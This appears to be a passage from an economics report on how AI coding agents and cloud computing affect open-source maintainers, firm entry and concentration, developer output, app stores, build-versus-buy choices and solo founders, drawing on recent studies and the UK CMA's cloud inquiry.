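Koren and colleagues built a model of this problem. They use "vibe coding" to mean telling an AI agent what to build and letting it choose and combine open-source packages, often without the user knowing which ones. Vibe coding makes every package easier to use, but it also means that fewer people visit the project, report faults or come across what the maintainer sells.

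In the model, people choose a package and then decide whether to use it directly or through AI. The share who use AI is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

ζ is how useful a package is through AI compared with using it directly, and θ measures how readily people switch between the two. If θ is 3 and AI makes a package a third more useful, v is about 0.7, so 70 percent of users go through AI. Having the choice multiplies the average usefulness of a package by (1 − v)^(−1/θ), which is 1.49 here.

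Developers decide whether to start a project before they know how good it will be. If it turns out well enough, they pay a further cost to release and maintain it. Koren and colleagues assume that all the reward comes from direct users, so a maintainer's income per user falls by 70 percent. The number of packages that are worth releasing falls by 70 percent as well. With the paper's preferred values for the other quantities, the effects on users work out like this:

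| Effect of 70 percent of users going through AI | What users get is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Packages are easier to use | 1.49 |
| There are 70 percent fewer packages | 0.45 |
| Average quality declines | 0.95 |
| All three together | 0.64 |

Users end up 36 percent worse off even though the tool is better. Quality declines because developers build new packages out of old ones. With fewer packages to build on, each new project takes more work, so fewer people start one.

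The result depends on θ being larger than σ, which measures how easily one package can replace another. The paper puts σ at 1.5, so packages are poor substitutes and users miss the ones that disappear. If σ were 4, losing 70 percent of packages would multiply what users get by 0.74 instead of 0.45, and they would come out about 10 percent ahead before any change in quality. A high θ makes things worse because people who switch easily may do so for a small improvement, and the maintainer still loses a user.

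It seems reasonable that two ways of using one package are closer substitutes than two different packages. The values of σ and θ are much less certain, because σ comes from a study of console video games and θ from experiments with earlier AI coding assistants. Koren and colleagues also treat the rapid spread of AI coding as a sign that θ is high, but they acknowledge that people might have switched quickly because the tools were much better. In that case, the gain in usefulness would offset more of the loss.

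The assumption about income matters more. In the model, when 70 percent of users go through AI, as many developers start projects as before only if income per user falls by no more than 11 percent. This could happen if AI users brought in at least 84 percent as much as direct users, or if at least 84 percent of income came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. Koren and colleagues think such sources provide well under 84 percent of income in many projects. But they also cite an estimate that large enterprises accounted for more than 69 percent of the market for open-source services in 2022, and those customers don't usually find a supplier by browsing its documentation.

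The model also leaves out administrators who fix Apache because their own server is broken, and who would do so without an audience or income. AI might still reduce such contributions, since an agent can patch a private copy in minutes and its user may never think to send the fix back. The model also assumes that people need a shared package for each task. If an agent can write a small package from scratch, losing the shared one harms users less than the model suggests.

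AI draws people away from public discussion, but so far there is no comparable evidence that it has shrunk the supply of open-source software. Koren and colleagues cite a study in which activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to it. Yet developers saved close to 5 billion changes on GitHub in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2019, according to WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits*. That count includes code that nobody else will ever use, and it doesn't measure whether anyone is maintaining the important packages.

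Maintainers may run short of time before money. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported that a fifth of the security reports it received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text, which volunteers spent hours checking. The founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, argues in *The privilege of AI in Open Source* that AI can make contributions easier to write without making them easier to review. He pays hundreds of dollars a month for AI tools and worries that contributors who can't afford them will fall behind. Yet the same tools could help people who have the skill to fix a fault but not the time to learn an unfamiliar codebase.

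Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers, much as Spotify pays musicians. Coding agents could record which packages they load, so the accounting would be fairly simple, although payment by use would tempt people to inflate the count. Persuading the companies to pay would be harder, because the licences that let AWS sell Elasticsearch without paying Elastic also let an agent use a package without anyone paying its author.

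## Cloud computing

Cloud computing is the rental of computers, storage or finished programs over the internet. Customers pay for what they use, while the supplier buys, houses and maintains the equipment. This business let AWS profit from Elastic's search program. AWS began in 2006, and its largest rivals are Microsoft and Google.

Firms that rent computing through the cloud avoid much of the fixed cost that gives large firms an advantage in building their own software. The cloud is therefore a good test of whether small firms do better when that cost is lower.

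### Renting a server by the hour

Suppose a start-up sells concert tickets. Two servers are enough on an ordinary day, but it needs 40 when a famous band's tickets go on sale, which adds up to 100 hours a year. A server costs $5,000, lasts four years and needs $1,000 a year for power and upkeep, so owning one costs $2,250 a year. A similar server rents for 50 cents an hour. (All these figures are invented.)

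| | Buying 40 servers | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before the first sale | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Cost per year | $90,000 | $10,660 |
| Money spent if the firm closes after six months | $220,000, less what the servers fetch second-hand | $5,330 |

Renting is cheaper here because most of the 40 servers would stand idle nearly all year. Buying is cheaper for a company that keeps its servers busy. At 50 cents an hour, renting a server costs more than owning it after 4,500 hours, or about half a year. A firm that needed 40 servers day and night would pay $175,200 a year to rent them, almost twice the cost of owning them. Caldarola and Fontanelli suggest that large firms may gain less from the cloud because they need a lot of computing and suppliers charge a markup on all of it.

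Real customers' savings are harder to establish. *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration* (Lu, Phillips and Yang, 2025) cites a survey of 27 organisations that used AWS. These organisations' infrastructure cost 31 percent less than equipment on their own premises, and unplanned outages fell from 7 a year to 1.9. But a survey of current users misses any organisation that tried the cloud, found it too expensive and left.

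### Small and young firms

Large, established companies were the first to take up personal computers and online selling, but the smallest firms used cloud computing at higher rates than the largest. Nicholas Bloom and Nicolas Pierri of Stanford tracked more than a million US firms and found that the share using the cloud rose from 0.3 percent in 2010 to 7 percent in 2016, according to SIEPR's *Cloudy with a chance of disruption*. Between 10 and 15 percent of firms with fewer than 25 employees used it, compared with 5 to 10 percent of those with 500 or more. Firms with about 100 employees used it least. One small company used it to store data on the movements of dairy cows to track pregnancies.

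A young company that already expects to grow has more reason to rent computing, so early adoption doesn't prove that the cloud helped these firms. Timothy DeStefano, Richard Kneller and Jonathan Timmis tried to isolate cloud adoption that did not result from a firm's own prospects by using the availability and expected speed of fibre broadband as it spread across Britain. Most cloud services need a fast connection, and a firm has little control over when fibre reaches its street. In a summary for VoxEU, they report that the cloud raised employment by roughly 28 percent a year at firms less than five years old at the start, and by 15 percent a year at older ones.

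Those effects are enormous. The yearly figures seem to come from dividing total growth evenly over the seven years from 2008 to 2015. If so, the cloud would have nearly tripled employment at young firms and doubled it at older ones. Fibre may have caused some of this growth, since it also helps firms sell online or work with distant customers, and the method would attribute that growth to the cloud. The finding that young firms gained more than older ones is easier to believe than the size of their gains.

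Sales grew about as much as employment, so the researchers found no significant change in output per worker. Young firms that adopted the cloud became less likely to open a second site. Older firms had to move their existing software to the cloud, which reduced the benefit. They closed some sites and moved staff among the rest, and their average employee ended up working 25 kilometres farther from headquarters.

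Caldarola and Fontanelli studied whether small firms gain more from the cloud than large ones, regardless of age. They combined French company accounts with surveys from 2016, 2018 and 2020, each covering about 9,000 firms. To isolate the effect of the cloud, they used differences in how often lightning strikes each area. Lightning causes power surges that make networks less reliable and more expensive to maintain, so stormy places tend to have worse broadband and firms there have more trouble using the cloud. Caldarola and Fontanelli found that buying cloud services raised firms' long-run growth, and that the effect was larger for small firms.

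Small firms benefited more than large firms from renting programs for accounting, office work and customer records, but no more than large firms from renting storage or raw computing power. The difficulty of installing and running business software may therefore have held small French firms back more than a lack of machines did.

Using lightning to estimate the effect of the cloud has the same weakness as using fibre, because poor broadband holds back many things besides cloud use. The surveys also leave out most firms with fewer than ten employees. Industries with more cloud users had slightly lower concentration, but this is only a correlation across broad sectors. Still, Lashkari and colleagues also studied France and found that cheaper IT as a whole favoured large firms, so the cloud seems to be an exception there.

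### Cheaper experiments

The cloud also makes it cheaper to find out whether a business idea works. Suppose an idea has a 1 in 20 chance of being worth $3 million to an investor, which makes it worth $150,000 on average. A test that costs $200,000 is not worth running, but it becomes worthwhile if rented computers bring the cost down to $50,000. An investor with $1 million can then test 20 such ideas instead of 5, which raises the chance of at least one success from 23 to 64 percent.

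Venture capitalists fund young companies in return for shares. According to Lu and colleagues, Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that the falling cost of starting a business changed how these investors invested, particularly in the early funding of software and service companies. More founders get a first chance this way, but in the example 19 out of 20 ideas still fail, and the founders lose the time they put into them.

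Lu and colleagues found that in China, after cloud prices fell, firms in industries more exposed to the cloud became about 50 percent more likely to raise money by selling shares. The increase was limited to medium-sized and large firms, and only large firms became more likely to raise venture capital.

### Entry, exit and concentration in China

The price of cloud computing in China fell sharply in 2013 and stayed low. The government let foreign suppliers in if they had a Chinese partner, several domestic suppliers started up, and a long price war began. Lu and colleagues used this to study how cheap computing changes the industries that buy it. They had a register of all Chinese firms for 2007 to 2018, divided into 89 industries. Without its control variables, their main equation is

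log E(X) = a + b(P × Cloud) + c(P × AI) + industry effect + year effect

E(X) is the expected number of firms that enter or leave an industry in a given year. P is 1 from 2013 and 0 before. Cloud and AI measure how exposed the industry was to each technology. The industry and year effects remove lasting differences between industries and changes that affected the whole country. b is positive if industries more exposed to the cloud gained extra new firms from 2013.

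The researchers measured each industry's exposure to cloud computing and AI using the business descriptions that Chinese firms must register. An industry scored high on Cloud if many of its firms in 2012 had used words such as "online", "web" or "software", and high on AI if many had used words such as "machine learning", "face recognition" or "automation". This table shows the estimated effect after 2013 of one standard deviation more exposure. A standard deviation is a common measure of how much industries differ.

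| Outcome | More exposure to cloud | More exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | +13% to +25% | No clear effect |
| Chance that a small firm closes | +18% | +1% |
| Chance that a medium-sized firm closes | +14% | −5% |
| Chance that a large firm closes | +12% | −22% |
| Concentration of sales | −19% to −28% | +10% to +14% |

The last row comes from a yearly tax survey of about 500,000 firms that ended in 2016. The row uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The score is 1,000 for ten equal firms, and 3,000 if one firm has half the market and five others have 10 percent each.

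Cloud computing helped new firms more than it helped existing small ones. Many more firms started, but more also closed, and the risk of closing rose most for small firms. Some of those that closed were probably older businesses that had bought their own equipment and now faced rivals that did not need to.

AI had nearly the opposite effect. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its cost, because a firm that wanted AI had to collect data and hire specialists however little it sold, and large firms already had more data. The accounts of listed companies support this explanation. Companies had fewer fixed assets relative to income after adopting the cloud, but more after adopting AI.

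The study measures AI by what Chinese firms wrote in their business descriptions in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Industries with a lot of AI and little cloud computing were mostly in manufacturing, where "automation" could mean a robot arm or a simple control system. Firms that pay for a general-purpose model by the token avoid most of the fixed cost, so they are more like cloud customers. The study is better evidence that fixed costs favour large firms than that AI favours them.

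Even the cloud results could partly reflect something else that favoured online businesses after 2013. The results held when Lu and colleagues accounted for three government policies, including a 2014 reform that abolished the minimum capital for starting a company, and the industries had shown no sign of diverging before 2013. But smartphones and online shopping were spreading quickly in China at the time, which would have drawn new firms into online industries even if servers had stayed expensive. Foreign suppliers can't explain much of what happened in the first year, because AWS didn't announce its Chinese service until December 2013.

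### Same servers, different results

*Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) uses records of how busy processors were at nearly 100,000 firms to study how well firms use the servers they rent. A firm that keeps ten servers 20 percent busy could do the same work on four servers at 50 percent and cut its bill by 60 percent.

Firms used the cloud 33 percent more efficiently after their first year, and their efficiency took about four years to level off. Firms that started out inefficient improved fastest, which reduced the differences between firms by 60 percent, but large differences remained even after ten years. When one division of a company improved, the others learned little from it. This suggests that the skill comes from practice and is hard to pass on, even within a company.

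Processor use is an imperfect measure of good management, because a hospital may keep spare servers running in case of an emergency, and a firm can run a useless program at full capacity. But the results fit Nagle's finding that only firms with suitable staff and equipment became more productive with free software. A supplier that charges by the hour also earns as much from an idle server as from a busy one, so part of the money inexperienced customers waste becomes its revenue.

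### Where the fixed cost went

The supplier buys the servers the ticket seller uses and spreads the cost over many customers. A hundred ticket sellers that each bought enough servers for their own busiest day would need 4,000. If no more than ten have a big sale at the same time, one supplier can serve them all with 580. A supplier with only three customers can't count on their busy days falling at different times, so it needs more spare servers for each customer. Economies of scale therefore still matter, but they now favour the largest cloud companies.

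The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) that AWS and Microsoft each receive up to 40 percent of UK customers' spending on cloud services. Google comes third, with a much smaller share.

AWS is also very profitable, with an operating profit of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, a margin of 37 percent. Google's cloud business made $6.1 billion on sales of $43.2 billion, or 14 percent. Microsoft doesn't publish a separate profit for Azure, its cloud platform. Operating profit includes the normal return on the suppliers' huge investment in data centres, so Nordhaus would count only part of it as profit from innovation. The figures also predate much of the recent spending on data centres for AI.

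Leaving a supplier can be expensive. Suppliers charge egress fees when customers move data out of their data centres. At five cents a gigabyte, a company with 500 terabytes would pay $25,000 to take its data elsewhere. Programs written for one supplier's database or security system may also need a lot of rewriting to work with another's.

Microsoft has a further advantage because it sells software that many companies run in the cloud. The CMA found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of this software than it charges Azure customers. Companies that depend on that software therefore pay more to run it on a rival's cloud.

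The cloud can make its customers' industries less concentrated even though a few firms dominate cloud computing itself. This is possible because ticket sellers, for example, compete with each other and not with AWS. If AWS raised its prices by 10 percent, all the ticket sellers that rent from it would pay more, so none of them would be at a disadvantage to the others. They would probably pass much of the increase on to ticket buyers.

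But the evidence on customers and the evidence on suppliers come from different countries. In China, customers' industries became less concentrated during a price war between suppliers, whereas the British regulator found too little competition among suppliers. Newcomers might gain less where suppliers face little pressure to cut prices. Caldarola and Fontanelli cite research showing that cloud prices fell significantly during the 2010s, so customers outside China gained too, but none of these studies measures how the savings were divided between customers and suppliers.

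### The British inquiry

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, referred the cloud market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023. In its final decision in July 2025, the inquiry group found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power. It recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether both companies should have "strategic market status" in cloud services, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*. This status would let the CMA set rules for how they treat customers and rivals. The CMA had provisionally estimated that customers could save more than £400 million a year if competition worked better, according to Travers Smith's *Cloud services*. Both companies criticised the final report.

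In March 2026 the CMA's board chose the milder course of monitoring voluntary steps by AWS and Microsoft. The two companies had offered to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch supplier, within a period of at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds at once. They also promised direct connections between their data centres. The board opened a formal investigation only into Microsoft's business software, which would let it deal with the high prices Microsoft charges rival clouds.

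Mark Boost, chief executive of Civo, a smaller British cloud supplier, said that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact", according to IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes expected the decision to raise questions about whether the CMA was making enough use of its new powers.

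Microsoft has since launched a managed private connection between Azure and AWS, according to Woollacott's *Multi-cloud with AWS and Azure just got a whole lot easier* (2026). In October the CMA nevertheless concluded that both companies could do more. In November it began collecting evidence on how developers control who may use which parts of a system and on their use of Kubernetes, an open-source program that runs software across many machines, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

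The CMA has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software and must decide by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). It has not opened a similar investigation into either company's cloud services.

Coding agents may make customers less dependent on their cloud suppliers. The CMA expects them to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least to some degree. If an agent can rewrite a program for another supplier's database in a day, a customer can more credibly threaten to leave and use that to bargain for a lower price. But agents can't remove egress fees or change what Microsoft charges its rivals. AWS and Microsoft are also introducing agents that help companies move programs from their own machines to the cloud, which could bring the largest suppliers more customers.

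## How AI coding tools have changed what is built, shipped and bought

AI coding tools, like rented servers, cost little to start using. Developers have used them long enough for economists to measure how much more code people write, how much of it ends up in finished programs, and whether customers use those programs or stop paying for other software.

### Three generations of tools

GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, began as an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. Agents that work beside a developer, such as Claude Code and a new mode of Copilot, followed in early 2025. A developer can ask such an agent to add a discount for regular customers, then watch and correct it as it changes several files and runs tests. In May 2025, GitHub and OpenAI released agents that work alone on a cloud computer. The developer assigns a task and checks the result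 at the end.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what each generation of AI coding tools added. They followed more than 100,000 developers, using GitHub's public records and confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot.

GitHub records work at several stages. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit. The developer then submits one or more commits in a pull request, asking colleagues to check the changes and add them to the project. From time to time the developers publish a release, a numbered version of the program for people to use.

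The study is a matched event study. It pairs each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who did not, and compares how their weekly output changed. The second developer's figures come from exactly a year earlier, because by 2025 many people whose code showed no sign of AI were probably using it anyway. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Rise in weekly output | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Agent working alone |
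|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Developers usually keep their older tools when they adopt a new one, so the effects add up. Commits rise by about 40 percent with autocomplete alone, 140 percent when developers add the first kind of agent, and 180 percent with all three tools. But using all three raises the number of projects by only about 50 percent and releases by 30 percent.

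These figures average each person's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who wrote very little before. The least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, made 217 percent more commits when using an agent. The most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7, made 62 percent more. Weighted by how much each group wrote, the overall rise is roughly 70 percent, not 109. The least active quarter gained less than one commit a week and the most active gained almost 13, so the gap between them narrowed in relative terms but widened in absolute terms.

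### Where the extra code gets stuck

Each stage of software production combines what comes out of the previous stage with human work. Somebody has to read the new code, decide whether it belongs in the program and test it with everything else. Demirer and colleagues describe how a gain passes from one stage to the next with this formula:

G₂ = [θ × G₁^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

G₁ is how many times a tool multiplies output at one stage, and G₂ is the resulting multiple of output at the next stage. θ measures how much a stage depends on the output of the stage before it. σ is the elasticity of substitution between that earlier stage's output and human effort. Extra code could make up for a shortage of reviewers if σ were very high, but would be useless without extra review if σ were zero.

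The values that fit autocomplete best are 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and applying the formula five times gives a prediction for every later stage:

| Stage | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

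Most of the loss comes at the first step, where the gain falls from 228 percent to about 50 percent. An elasticity as low as 0.25 means that code and human effort are strong complements, which would cap what faster coding alone could achieve.

But the 0.25 figure describes autocomplete in 2022, when people still did all the work that came after typing the code. It also rests on the assumption that θ and σ are the same at every stage, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. For agents that work beside a developer, the formula underpredicts the gains in files, commits and pull requests by roughly two thirds, probably because the agents help with these stages directly, which moves the bottleneck as they take over more of the work.

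### Is AI really the cause?

Developers may try a new tool just as they start a big project, when they would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by studying two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages programs so that they run on different machines). Commits jumped after people adopted either one, but the increase soon faded for GitHub Pro and settled at 23 percent for Docker. Docker may itself help people work faster, so 23 percent is a cautious estimate of how much the timing of adoption could inflate the results, and it is still far below 109 percent.

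The timing also suggests that the tools caused the gain. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A busy period that began in the spring would not explain this later rise.

The estimate for releases is less reliable. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which left about 2,800 of the 17,300 Claude Code users. The figure therefore excludes people who published their first program because an agent made it possible, and they matter most if cheap tools are to spread the gains. Releases rose 29 percent among Claude Code users but did not clearly change among users of Codex or of the Copilot agent that works beside a developer. This may be because Claude Code is better or because it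 attracts more skilled programmers.

The study covers only public code. GitHub's internal records for November 2025 show that the public data identified about a quarter of the people using agents that work alone, but captured 73 percent of those people's agent use.

### Inside companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work that GitHub's public records miss. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, including the workers' use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late or not at all. Security checks and legal approval take much longer at some firms than others, so the date of adoption may have little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

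After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Earlier AI assistants had much smaller effects, and only the 9 percent rise in commits was statistically significant. Finished work, which the study measured by completed tasks and projects, rose slightly with both kinds of tool, but not by a statistically significant amount. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Tasks did not get noticeably bigger, so the task count probably doesn't understate the increase in finished work by much.

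As the extra code piled up in review, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Under those conditions, engineers who can quickly judge code become more valuable, and firms that already employ them can get more out of an agent that anyone can rent. Total employment at the firms studied did not measurably change.

Chen and Stratton found much smaller gains in commits than the GitHub study did, but they measured whole firms, which count as adopters even if most of their engineers ignore the tool. If a quarter of a firm's engineers used agents and doubled their commits, the firm's total would rise by only 25 percent. Many developers in the GitHub study also chose the tool themselves, presumably because they expected it to help. Both studies still found large gains in code and much smaller ones in finished software.

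A trial from early 2025 found that programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The research organisation METR had 16 developers do 246 tasks on projects they already knew, and allowed AI on half of the tasks. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor Pro or the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to Fortune.

That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 new ones were an estimated 4 percent faster, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because 30 to 50 percent of developers had kept tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said that some tasks took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

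In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that these answers are too high, but even enthusiastic users evidently don't believe that they use all the time they save to produce something useful.

None of these studies covers the strongest current models. Demirer and colleagues' data on developers end in March 2026, when the newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. By September, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were available. Better models could ease the review bottleneck by making fewer mistakes, or worsen it by producing more code to check.

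### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four marketplaces up to May 2026. Apple's app store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps in Google's store fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Only on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did the number of new products not accelerate.

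People did not use more new software as a result. In the three stores with usage data, the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months was no higher than before. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

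Many of the extra apps may be poor, since an agent can write a program that isn't worth using. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but compete for the same limited attention from users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which is the case.

They also argue that the figures rule out the main ways the extra apps could have benefited users, including by suiting some people better than existing apps. That seems too strong. If the number of new iPhone apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 percent, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. Total use could stay flat while more people found an app that suited them. Ratings are also a rough measure of value, and three months is a short time for an unknown product to find users.

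App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves. A stock-control program that an AI agent writes for a chain of four bakeries will never appear in an app store, but it may be worth more to its owner than thousands of unused apps.

### Build or buy

A company that can build such a program may also cancel something it now pays for. Malo and colleagues argue that software companies may soon compete with their own customers, and list the costs that a customer would need to compare:

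Cost of buying = subscription + connecting it to other systems + administration + being locked in

Cost of building = writing + checking + moving to the new program + hosting and maintenance + expected cost of failures

The customer should build if the second total is lower, after allowing for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust. Malo and colleagues don't estimate these costs. The table below uses invented figures for an office of 20 people that needs a screen recorder for three years.

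| Buying | Cost | Building | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription at $15 per person per month | $10,800 | Writing the program with an agent | $1,500 |
| All other costs | $1,000 | Checking that it works | $1,500 |
| | | Moving old recordings | $500 |
| | | Hosting and maintenance at $120 a month | $4,320 |
| | | A 5% risk of a failure that costs $20,000 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | **$11,800** | **Total** | **$8,820** |

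Building the program here saves the office about $3,000 compared with buying one. If the agent wrote it for free, the office would save only another $1,500. If maintenance cost $100 a month more than expected, buying would be cheaper. The price of writing code is a small part of the decision, and writing code is also a small part of getting a program to its users.

The comparison also depends heavily on the customer's size. An office of five would pay only $2,700 in subscriptions and should keep buying. A company with 2,000 users would pay more than $1 million, so building would make sense even if it cost 50 times as much as in the table. A credible threat to build might be enough to win it a discount. When software companies charge per person, the option to build is therefore worth most to their largest customers, unless somebody publishes a replacement that small ones can use too.

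Current models can do a lot of the coding, but doing it reliably is harder. On Vibe Code Bench, which tests models on building web applications from short descriptions, nine recent models had average scores of 86 to 92 percent for working functions. Malo and colleagues cite METR's estimate that one model released in April 2026 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person about 17 hours, which is slightly beyond what METR can measure reliably. The estimate falls to about three hours for an 80 percent chance of success, so a customer who depends on the result still has to find the failures.

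### Are customers buying less?

The strongest evidence that companies are choosing to build software rather than buy it comes from a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Thirty-two percent said their organisation had decided against buying at least one program or added feature because its own staff could make an equivalent with coding agents.

The 32 percent includes any organisation that cancelled even one purchase, so a company that skipped a $200 add-on counts the same as one that replaced its accounting system. The survey also didn't measure whether the home-made programs worked or stayed in use. In a separate 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, 18.6 percent of developers who build software for their own organisations said they were replacing paid suppliers, while far more were writing small scripts or tools for their team.

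US software investment has so far shifted toward packaged software and away from software that firms build for themselves. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of the total in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while the share that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent.

These figures can miss much of the software that firms build for themselves. Government statisticians value that software by what firms pay their developers, so if the same staff write twice as many programs with agents, the recorded value doesn't change. Packaged software's share could also rise because suppliers charge more. And the figures stop in 2025, so they don't cover the models that McKinsey's respondents were using in 2026. Still, they make it unlikely that customers had abandoned packaged software in large numbers by 2025, since that would have reduced spending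 on it whatever happened to in-house work.

A new free program can also grow without shrinking the product it imitates. Bruno is an open-source alternative to Postman, which developers use to test connections between programs. On Homebrew, a service for installing Mac software, Bruno had 75,820 installations in the latest year, more than half as many as Postman. But Postman's installations had more than doubled since 2019. Bruno predates ChatGPT, so its success may owe little to AI.

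Some customers may be doing without freelancers. In its latest quarter, the freelance marketplace Fiverr had 21.9 percent fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue fell 15.5 percent. Its managers partly blamed AI. At Upwork, a larger rival, the value of work sold fell only 3.6 percent. Both sites cover many services besides programming.

### Twelve applications in twelve days

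The Craft suite shows how fast AI agents and volunteers can now write software. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, its developers started 12 open-source applications, each intended to compete with a commercial program such as Photoshop, Premiere Pro, AutoCAD or Excel. After 12 days of public work, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code. At least 61 percent of the commits credited an AI tool, most often Claude Opus 5.5.

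The makers estimated that the typical application was about 50 percent ready for real work. They rated the drawing program highest, at 62 percent, and the program modelled on AutoCAD lowest, at 38 percent. They labelled nine of the 12 applications as alpha versions, meaning early and unstable, and the other three as even earlier versions.

Suppose a small office pays for Adobe Acrobat and wants to switch to the suite's PDF program. The code is free, but the other costs in the comparison remain. Someone has to check that forms look right when clients open them, retrain the staff and decide what to do if a signed contract won't open. An office that only merges files might be able to switch quite soon, even if the program's makers consider it half finished. A publisher that prepares books for a printer needs far more of Acrobat's functions and has more to lose from a mistake.

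The suite has its own review problem, because somebody has to sort the good contributions from the bad. In those 12 days, 876 people from outside the project proposed changes to the code and 2,075 reported faults or made requests. The automated checks passed 87 percent of the time for the drawing program but only 47 percent for the spreadsheet. These rates include proposed changes that may never be accepted, so they don't measure the quality of the finished programs.

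Users downloaded files from the suite about 4.1 million times, including automatic updates. It's impossible to tell how many users cancelled a subscription. If the programs become dependable, the gain will go mostly to people who now pay for commercial programs and people who could never afford them. If the volunteers stop contributing, users will have a lot of code that nobody maintains.

### New firms and solo founders

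Cheap programming also lets people start companies they could not otherwise have afforded. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) describes two studies that compare industries by how much AI can help with their work. Marchesi and Tang estimate that after ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI is most useful for starting a business. These firms were also more likely to survive and grow. Bena, Bian and Giannetti found about 20 percent more start-ups in industries more exposed to AI, including outside the usual centres of venture capital. The new firms were smaller, but total employment and wages in those industries grew.

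More founders are working alone. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports that by 2025, the number of new ventures with one founder had grown nearly 90 percent more than the number with a team. On Carta, a platform that tracks who owns a company's shares, 36 percent of new start-ups had a solo founder in 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to its *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026). AI can't be the only cause, because that percentage has doubled over ten years and some of the rise came before ChatGPT. Calcalist cites data from altshare, which also manages share records, showing that nearly a quarter of new start-ups have a solo founder, almost double the proportion four years ago.

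Many of these businesses earn very little. Stripe, a payments company, helps founders set up companies through its Atlas service. According to Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, the median solo founder's revenue in the first six months was 23 percent lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue at the top tenth was 19 percent higher. The top tenth made about 34 times as much as the median founder four years ago and 61 times as much in 2025. The yearly changes imply that the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so most of the widening happened in 2025, the year coding agents arrived.

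Median revenue could have fallen because AI persuaded many people to try an idea in their spare time. Their tiny revenues would pull the median down even if everyone else earned as much as before. Stripe says the number of solo founders earning more than $100,000 a year has grown by a third since 2022. But as in app stores, entry has become easier while most of the money goes to a few.

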